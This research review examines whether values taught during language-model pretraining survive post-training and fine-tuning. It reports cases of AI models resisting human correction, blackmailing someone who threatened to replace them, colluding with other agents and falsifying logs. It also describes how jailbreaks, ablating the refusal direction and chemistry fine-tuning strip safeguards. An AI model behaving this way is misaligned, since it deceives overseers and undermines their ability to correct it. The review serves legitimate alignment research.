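All models received the same fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations before the main tests. One test has 678 scenarios, each with four possible actions, only one of which fits the constitution. In one scenario, a town wants more households to pledge to compost. The correct action is to give households the data and let them decide, while a wrong one is to hang tags on their doors that shame them by comparing them with their neighbors. The researchers treat 217 of the scenarios as hard because a small reference model usually got them wrong.

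The other main test uses published dilemmas with two options. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. Hiding them counts as deception, and a model's score is the share of risky choices it makes. The researchers rechecked the labels that mark choices as risky and found only 43 percent clearly correct. They used only those labels, although the others gave the same ranking of models.

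The first-token model led on both tests. These are its leads in percentage points:

| Comparison | 1.7B parameters, 100B tokens | 3B parameters, 500B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, over midtraining | about 4 | 19 |
| Dilemmas, over ordinary | about 2 | 18 |
| Hard constitution questions, over midtraining | about 7 | 14 |
| Hard constitution questions, over ordinary | about 6 | 18 |

Minder and colleagues conclude that the advantage of starting at the first token grows with the pretraining budget. But they compared only two sizes, and the larger run had more parameters, more tokens per parameter and five times as many reflections. The smaller models may also have been too weak for the tests. On the full set of constitution questions, where guessing would score 25 percent, the small ordinary model scored 26, the small midtraining model 28 and the small first-token model 37. On the hard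 questions, the small model with both placements did no better than the models without early reflections, which makes the 7-point lead look less reliable.

The larger first-token model's choices in the dilemmas put truthfulness and justice first, while those of the ordinary, filtered and midtraining models favored learning and creativity. The two models with early reflections ordered 75 and 65 percent of value pairs as the researchers expected from the constitution, compared with 28 to 32 percent for the others. With only 16 values to rank, none of these figures differs significantly from chance. The small models showed no such shift in ranking.

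The result was reversed in one category of risk, where the larger ordinary model was the least likely to choose actions that resist human attempts to correct or modify an AI. None of the 35 articles is about an AI accepting correction, so a model can learn this constitution well and still do worse on a behavior that is very important for safety.

### Jailbreaks and an early claim that didn't hold up

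The researchers also tested the models with eight sets of attacks designed to elicit harmful answers. For most attacks, they counted an attempt as successful if any of five answers was harmful. All three models with reflections resisted better than the two without, and did not refuse harmless requests more often. At both sizes, the midtraining model did as well as the first-token model or slightly better. The researchers suspect that recent reflections strengthen the refusals learned in post-training, which fits the evidence that recent text leaves a stronger trace in a model's weights.

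In an earlier post about the 1.7-billion-parameter models, Minder, Jiao and colleagues had reported the opposite, that the midtraining model was less safe than the first-token model. Readers objected that the difference wasn't statistically significant and came mainly from one set of persuasively worded requests, on which attacks succeeded 6 percent of the time against the midtraining model and never against the first-token model. In the later paper this set has 50 requests, so 6 percent would be three. The researchers largely accepted the criticism, and the first-token model's advantage disappeared in the paper's broader tests.

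### A lead that grew while early updates faded

Both runs used a peak learning rate of 0.0002 and a weight decay of 0.1. Under the calculation that treats the weights as an average of past updates, an update made 10 percent of the way through the 100-billion-token run keeps about 42 percent of its original contribution to the weights by the end of training. In the 500-billion-token run, an update made at the same point keeps about 1 percent, and updates from the second half make up about 90 percent of the average.

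The first-token model's lead was smaller in the shorter run, on both the dilemmas and the hard questions. If the lead came from the earliest lessons surviving directly in the weights, it should have been larger there. This suggests that the lead comes mostly from reflections later in the run, or from what the model built on the early ones. The average can't separate these explanations because it leaves out path dependence. The weakness of the small models also complicates the comparison.

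The researchers could test this by continuing to train the larger first-token model on ordinary documents without reflections, starting from the checkpoint they saved after its first 49 billion tokens. At the speed they report, this would take about 5,700 hours on GH200 processors. Outsiders can't continue the run exactly, because the published checkpoints contain only the weights.

### Why post-training has to match

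Before post-training, the reflections had hardly changed the larger model's choices. The first-token base model answered 52.1 percent of the constitution questions correctly and the ordinary one 49.3 percent, a difference that chance could explain. After fine-tuning, they scored 66.7 and 55.2 percent. On the dilemmas, the gap grew from 2.8 to 18.2 points. The prompts differed between the two stages, so only the gaps are comparable. Akter and colleagues found a similar delayed benefit from high-quality reasoning data.

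The same Qwen model that wrote the reflections also wrote the assistant's answers in the fine-tuning data, with the constitution in view, and these answers include first-person reflections and article numbers. When the researchers used the same questions with their original answers instead, the first-token model's advantage on the dilemmas did not appear. Fine-tuning on the matched answers helped the midtraining model only about as much as it helped the ordinary one.

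Minder and colleagues explain this with the persona selection model, a theory from Anthropic researchers. It holds that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and post-training mainly determines which of them becomes the assistant. The reflections add another character with a consistent voice and values. Answers in the same voice lead the model to treat the assistant as that character, which the researchers call persona binding. If the answers use another voice, the model may treat the assistant as a different character, and the values in the reflections then have little influence on the assistant.

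It isn't settled which features have to match. In the earlier post, Minder and colleagues found that reusing the marker from pretraining improved resistance to jailbreaks, and that using a different marker eliminated the benefit. At the larger scale, the marker made little difference and the content of the answers mattered most, especially for the dilemmas. Varying the share of safety examples in fine-tuning from 0 to 60 percent had little effect on either test of values.

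To check whether anything specific carries over from pretraining, the researchers chose five articles and removed every fine-tuning example that cited each one. They then asked questions that would normally lead the model to cite that article. On average, the first-token model still cited the article at 21 percent of its usual rate, though it never cited the one that was very rare in pretraining. The ordinary model cited none of the five, but nothing in its training could have taught it their numbers.

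This is good evidence that the assistant can use something it learned only in pretraining. It is weaker evidence about values, because citing an article is closer to recalling a fact than to acting on a principle. The comparison also leaves out the midtraining model, so it can't show whether the reflections had to come early.

### Attempts to remove the values

Refusals were easier to remove than values. The researchers compared the models' activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, took the average difference as the direction for refusal, and removed it from the weights. Every model became easy to jailbreak, and those with reflections lost the most protection. Performance on the value tests also got worse, but both models with early reflections kept their lead. General ability changed by at most 3 points.

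Replacing the chat format with plain text labeled "User" and "Assistant" again broke down the models' resistance to jailbreaks while barely changing their values. A model can therefore lose one safety-related behavior and keep another, so testing only refusals would give a misleading picture of what it retained.

Finally, the researchers trained the finished assistants on 60,000 chemistry examples. The success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to 20–60 percent, depending on the model, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Values weakened in every model, though starting from the first token still gave an advantage. Adding 3,000 safety examples from the original fine-tuning data, equal to 5 percent of the chemistry data, brought the success rate back to about 2 percent and reversed most of the loss in values.

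The chemistry result calls for some caution. The training also damaged the models' ability to answer with a single letter, so the researchers had to change the prompt for the constitution questions. As a result, they measured the constitution scores differently before and after the chemistry training.

### How far the results can be trusted

The study reports one training run per condition, and its error bars cover only variation between test questions. Chance seems an unlikely explanation for a lead of 18 or 19 points, but smaller differences, including most of those between the small models, could easily come from the random seed.

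The value tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers rather than scoring what it writes. The researchers used this method because the small models picked the first option about 95 percent of the time when asked to choose a letter, and often hedged or refused when writing freely. They also changed the order of the options to cancel the bias toward the first. The scores show which action a model assigns a higher probability, but it may act differently in a long conversation or while using tools.

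High scores on the constitution questions may partly reflect ability. A much larger Qwen model answered 94 percent of a sample correctly without seeing the constitution, so general moral reasoning is enough to answer most of the questions. In one control, third-person reflections with much the same content left a small model scoring close to the ordinary one, which is evidence that the original reflections did not simply teach more moral reasoning. But that experiment used the 1.7-billion-parameter models, whose scores were near chance.

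Minder and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning for post-training, and they say that whether persona binding survives reinforcement learning is an open problem. Their largest model has 3 billion parameters, so it is also unknown whether the result holds for much larger models.

### Why stories about AI worked nearly as well late

Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that aligned stories worked almost as well when added in a short continuation after midtraining as when included throughout training. The amount of data can't explain the disagreement, because the model given stories only in the continuation was trained on far fewer of them. Equal amounts would probably have made late placement look even better.

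Both studies ask a model to choose between two written options in a scenario about an AI, so their measures are fairly similar. They differ more in how closely the training texts resemble the test. Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of stories for each question based on an article, whereas the reflections never target the dilemmas. Adding such texts late in the run may be enough when they closely resemble the test, and including them throughout may help more when the model has to generalize. The constitution questions fit this explanation less well, because they cover the same articles as the reflections and midtraining still had little effect.

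The kind of text probably matters as well. A story about an AI admitting a mistake shows directly how an AI behaves, and such stories changed the base model's choices before any post-training. A reflection on a web page shows how one writer judges that page, so to use it in a dilemma, the model has to connect the writer with the assistant and apply the writer's values to a new situation. Half a billion tokens at the end of training may be enough for the model to learn from the stories but too few for it to learn from the reflections.

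Post-training is the best-supported explanation, because the persona study tested it directly. Tice and colleagues used general-purpose conversations and preference pairs that they had not written to match their stories. When the persona study replaced matched answers with ordinary ones, its first-token model lost most of its advantage on the dilemmas too. Continuous lessons may therefore give a model something that late lessons don't, but that affects its choices only if post-training draws on it. If so, a developer who uses standard post-training data would see little benefit from starting early.

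The studies' findings on refusing harmful requests mostly agree. Midtraining was enough to teach refusal in the persona study, and Sam and colleagues found no clear benefit from safety data in the first fifth of the run when they used ordinary sampling.

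## Whether early-learned behavior survives post-training and later fine-tuning

Post-training can still change a disposition that lasts to the end of pretraining, and so can any later fine-tuning by companies that adapt the assistant to their own products. These stages use far less data than pretraining, but much of that data directly trains how the model responds.

### How much post-training erases

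Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 models with the checkpoints they came from. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it, because gains on some questions can hide losses on others in an average score. They then subtracted the losses that guessing alone would produce:

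$$F_{\text{true}} = F - \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-b)$$

Here $F$ is the share of questions lost, $k$ is the number of answer choices, and $a$ and $b$ are the accuracies before and after. A model that scores 70 percent both times on four-choice questions would lose 3 percent of them by chance.

In most cases, models went from right to wrong on less than 20 percent of the questions after instruction tuning. The losses were largest in culture and general knowledge, and larger models lost less. Reasoning training that started from base models gave similar results. Some of these losses may not be real forgetting, since a model can know an answer and fail to give it in the expected form. Ordinary post-training therefore leaves most of a model's tested knowledge in place, but the comparison doesn't distinguish what the model learned early in pretraining from what it learned late.

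### Showing post-training data during pretraining

A model may retain a skill better if it first encountered the skill in pretraining. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models of 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens, mostly web text. Depending on the model, the pretraining data also included 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of a small dataset, such as writing about music, which the model saw once. They then post-trained each model on that small dataset until its loss on unseen text of the same kind stopped improving. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 200 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as writing about chemistry, and measured its loss on the music text again.

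After post-training, all the models had nearly the same loss on music. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen more music in pretraining had a lower loss on music. A test right after post-training would have shown none of this benefit, much as the benefits of reasoning data and written values mostly did not appear until fine-tuning.

In that experiment, more exposure in pretraining also meant more exposure in total. Feng and colleagues therefore ran another version where every model saw the music dataset exactly once, split between pretraining and post-training. Moving more of it into pretraining raised the loss on music after post-training but lowered it after the later fine-tuning on chemistry. They report that retention improved consistently as the share in pretraining grew, which would make the all-pretraining split the best for retention. They nevertheless conclude that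 the best split lies between the extremes, which makes sense for a developer who cares about performance both before and after the later fine-tuning.

Mixing improved the trade-off between keeping the old skill and learning the new one across a wide range of settings in four combinations of music, chemistry and instruction data. In models with 1 billion parameters, it helped for music and for Tulu 3, a broad instruction dataset that includes safety examples, but it did not noticeably help for FLAN, another instruction dataset.

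Feng and colleagues also looked for the pattern in a public model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They fine-tuned its instruction-tuned version on chemistry and measured the change in loss on 50,000 of its instruction examples. Loss rose less on examples that the base model had predicted well. Among examples that the instruction-tuned model predicted equally well, loss rose about a quarter as much on those the base model had predicted better. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because a base model can predict an example well without having seen anything like it early in training, for instance if the wording is simple.

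"Early" in this study means before post-training, so the results favor placing the data throughout training over using it only in fine-tuning. The study measured only loss, and a model's refusals can weaken even while its loss on safety examples stays low.

### A linear model of the benefit

To explain the results, Feng and colleagues analyzed a network with two layers and no nonlinear steps, $W_1W_2$. Each task is a matrix that the network has to reproduce, and the matrix's singular values give the strengths of separate features. The theory has three kinds of feature:

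| Feature | Web text | Music | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Active | Active, same strength | Active, same strength |
| Inconsistent | Active | Active, much stronger | Active, weaker than for music |
| Specialized | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

When such a network starts from very small weights, it learns strong features before weak ones. Without music in pretraining, the specialized features have zero strength in the data, so the network never learns them. If music makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data, their strength rises to $\alpha\beta$, where $\beta$ is their strength in music alone.

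During post-training, each feature changes at a rate that depends on its current size, so a feature at zero stays at zero. A network that was not trained on music in pretraining can therefore fit music only by changing the inconsistent features, which web text and chemistry also use. Fine-tuning on chemistry changes those features again and undoes what the network learned about music. A network trained on music early in pretraining can instead fit music with its specialized features. Chemistry never activates these features, so the gradient along them is zero and fine-tuning leaves them unchanged.

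The explanation is plausible, but the published proof has a problem. It assumes that music strengthens each inconsistent feature by more than $2\beta$. It also assumes that some mixture makes the specialized features stronger than the inconsistent ones:

$$\alpha\beta > (1-\alpha)\,s_{\text{web}} + \alpha\, s_{\text{music}}$$

Here $s_{\text{web}}$ and $s_{\text{music}}$ are the strengths of an inconsistent feature in each kind of text. Singular values can't be negative, so $s_{\text{music}}$ must be more than $2\beta$. If the mixture contains any music, the right side is then more than $2\alpha\beta$, so the two assumptions can't both hold. Real networks might still separate features in this way, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do. Real networks can also form new features during post-training, which would weaken the advantage of early exposure.

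### Reversion toward pretraining behavior

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) claim in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuning tends to return a model to the behavior it had after pretraining, which they call elasticity. If they are right, values taught in pretraining should be the ones that last.

Their argument treats training as compression, because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. A model with limited capacity has to divide it among its datasets, and it saves the most by favoring the largest. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data, and $D_3$ a small amount of new data. Their theorem states that

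$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses $D_1$ and $D_2$, and $l$ is the size of $D_3$ relative to $D_2$. New data therefore harms the alignment data more, roughly in proportion to the difference in size. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. For Olmo 3, the ratio of pretraining to post-training data is about 130.

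They tested the idea by fine-tuning two models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples had better scores before the second round of fine-tuning, but their scores then fell faster and ended lower. The decline later slowed, which the researchers interpret as the model nearing its pretraining behavior. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in later pretraining checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small model.

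The theorem from Ji and colleagues gives no reason to teach values at the start of pretraining. It assumes the model trains on all the data at once, so only the amount of each kind matters. Real training gives older updates less weight, so the earliest data should contribute least to the model's tendency to return to its pretrained behavior after fine-tuning. The theorem also depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed, which Ji and colleagues describe as its main theoretical limitation.

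Their experiments also leave room for other explanations, because training on unsafe answers directly opposes safety and would lower the scores even without any pull from pretraining. Tice and colleagues instead trained their finished assistants on another 728 million tokens of harmless, ordinary conversations. The rate of misaligned choices stayed near its post-training level whichever stories the model had seen, and they found no sign of elasticity. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts the elasticity account but proposes that the examples least like what the aligned model would have written trigger reversion much more than others. Ordinary conversations may contain few such examples.

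A rival theory needs no memory of pretraining. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived how fine-tuning changes the probability $S$ that a model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest case, for a single token,

$$\Delta S \propto S(1-S)\,\big[(1-S)\,c_- - S\,c_+ + d\,\big]$$

where $c_+$ and $c_-$ measure how narrowly the model concentrates on a few aligned or misaligned answers, and $d$ is the pull of the new training data. If $c_+$ and $c_-$ are equal, the terms before $d$ push $S$ down when it is above one half and up when it is below. A strongly misaligned model should therefore rebound too, toward alignment, whatever it learned in pretraining.

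Huang and colleagues also found that models that had lost their alignment regained it faster than they had first learned it. This happened for safety, sentiment and emergent misalignment. The speech networks showed the same kind of savings for German. A model that had simply returned to its pretraining state would show no savings.

### Longer pretraining and fragile abilities

Other experiments suggest that long pretraining makes a model's pretrained abilities easier to damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on instruction data. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was up to 3 percent worse at following instructions and 2 percent worse on science questions. Its overall performance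 had fallen to about that of a model with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

No such effect appeared in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. In the smaller model, it began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. If that ratio determines when the effect starts, a 7-billion-parameter model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to show it, but nobody has established that the ratio is what matters.

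The OLMo checkpoints came from different points in one run, so their learning rates differed. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with the learning rate falling to zero. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights raised the loss more in models pretrained on more tokens, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

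Their theory uses the same kind of two-layer linear network. Let $\tilde{L}_n$ be the expected loss after adding noise to a network that has learned $n$ features. Then

$$\tilde{L}_n - \tilde{L}_{n-1} \ge (2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

where $d$ is now the number of dimensions, $\gamma$ is the size of the noise and $\sigma_n$ is the strength of the newest feature. Each new feature lowers the ordinary loss but gives the noise another way to distort the output. The network learns strong features first, so later ones help less and less. Once $\sigma_n$ falls below $2d\gamma^2$, learning another feature makes the noisy network worse.

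Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the fragility to the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining. The lower rate lets the model settle where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply, so later fine-tuning does more damage. In tests on four models with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuning with smaller steps preserved more general ability, even when the models fitted the new data equally well. Learning rate decay may not fully explain the fragility, because Springer and colleagues' small models all ended at a learning rate of zero. However, the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates.

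The results on reversion and on overtraining are compatible, although one suggests that more pretraining makes pretrained behavior harder to displace and the other that it makes pretrained abilities easier to damage. Ji and colleagues measured how quickly a fine-tuned behavior disappears, while Springer and colleagues measured how much pretrained ability does. A model that is more sensitive to every update would lose both faster. TinyLlama has about a billion parameters, and the checkpoints Ji and colleagues tested had 2 to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, close to where overtraining appeared in OLMo. Greater sensitivity could therefore explain why the later checkpoints rebounded faster.

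The explanations conflict. The spring analogy implies that a given amount of fine-tuning should disturb pretrained behavior less when the model has seen more pretraining data, but in the controlled experiments, fine-tuning disturbed it more. If a developer teaches values in pretraining in the hope of protecting them, a longer run might therefore leave those values more exposed to later fine-tuning. However, Springer and colleagues measured general abilities, and values might respond differently.

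### Stories about AI and heavy reasoning training

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, tested whether the effect of Tice and colleagues' stories survives reinforcement learning in a model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers trained one copy of the base model on 230,000 of the aligned stories, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misaligned stories. A third copy received neither set. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training, and ended with similar general ability.

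| Test | Aligned against misaligned stories | Compared with no stories |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions like the stories | Aligned stories better | Aligned better, misaligned worse |
| Chat | Mostly similar | Both the same or better |
| Tasks with tools or code | Mixed | No significant difference on average |

The effect on multiple-choice questions was smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and smaller still on the textbook questions. In chat, the model with aligned stories was less likely to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it, but the model with misaligned stories did better on a test of concern for human wellbeing. In the practical tasks, the model with aligned stories did best at not colluding with other agents and not falsifying logs, and worst at checking long documents.

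OpenAI suggests that both kinds of story may help in chat because they make alignment more prominent to the model, which lets reinforcement learning improve its behavior more efficiently. This resembles the earlier finding that misaligned stories throughout pretraining left a model more aligned after post-training.

The Geodesic researchers, who had made the story dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, read the results more favorably. They pointed out that the effect on similar questions had survived much heavier reinforcement learning, that the stories had not reduced general ability, and that results on some scheming tests had improved. They expected a better dataset to do more for practical tasks. They also accepted that misaligned stories had mostly helped as much as aligned ones, and that making alignment more prominent probably explained most of the effect. That concession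 matters more than the scattered gains, because a method for instilling values has to work better with good examples than with bad ones.

The study doesn't show that values taught early would fail in the same way. The stories were introduced after pretraining, and the study lists earlier insertion as future work. The post-training also had no content that matched the stories, and the experiments on written values suggest that such a match is important.

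### Whether planted lessons could backfire

All these methods assume that a model will accept the lessons in its training data. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an online essay whose author calls it speculative, argues that a more capable model might not. The model might recognize the stories as fabricated, since language models write them and nothing else in the training data refers to them, and conclude that its developers had tried to mislead it. The essay cites work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues in which models learned to judge the quality of documents and absorbed information from good and bad ones differently. The training data also includes many novels and films about children who discover that their parents raised them on lies, and the model might take on the character of the rebellious child. That character could be hard to remove for the same reason that developers hope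 good values would be hard to remove.

Commenters replied that no evidence supports this and that a model seems more likely to resent later training that changes its values than the training that formed them. They cited a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues in which the stated reliability of a source made little difference to how well models absorbed synthetic documents. The author answered that the same study found implanted beliefs to be brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge, and that it used about 20 million tokens, whereas the stories about AI amount to billions of tokens.

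Another commenter argued that the model would have to understand its own situation during pretraining or recall the documents in detail afterwards. Detailed recall seems unlikely given the evidence about memorization, especially for stories that each appear once, early in a long run. The author replied that the model needn't recall them, because it could represent synthetic and real documents differently during pretraining, and the assistant's character could draw on that difference later. Feature studies suggest this is possible in principle, but nobody has tested it with stories of this kind.

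OpenAI's experiment is slightly reassuring because its model was no worse on average with the aligned stories than without them. But the author is worried about more capable models, and the experiment can't rule out the problem there.

Several of the proposed remedies would be easy to try. Developers could state in the documents that they are synthetic and explain their purpose, or show the model more of the real documents that portray AI well, if enough exist. The author prefers material that, like Claude's constitution, teaches principles without making claims about the world. The reflections in synthetic persona pretraining come close to this because they don't invent events.
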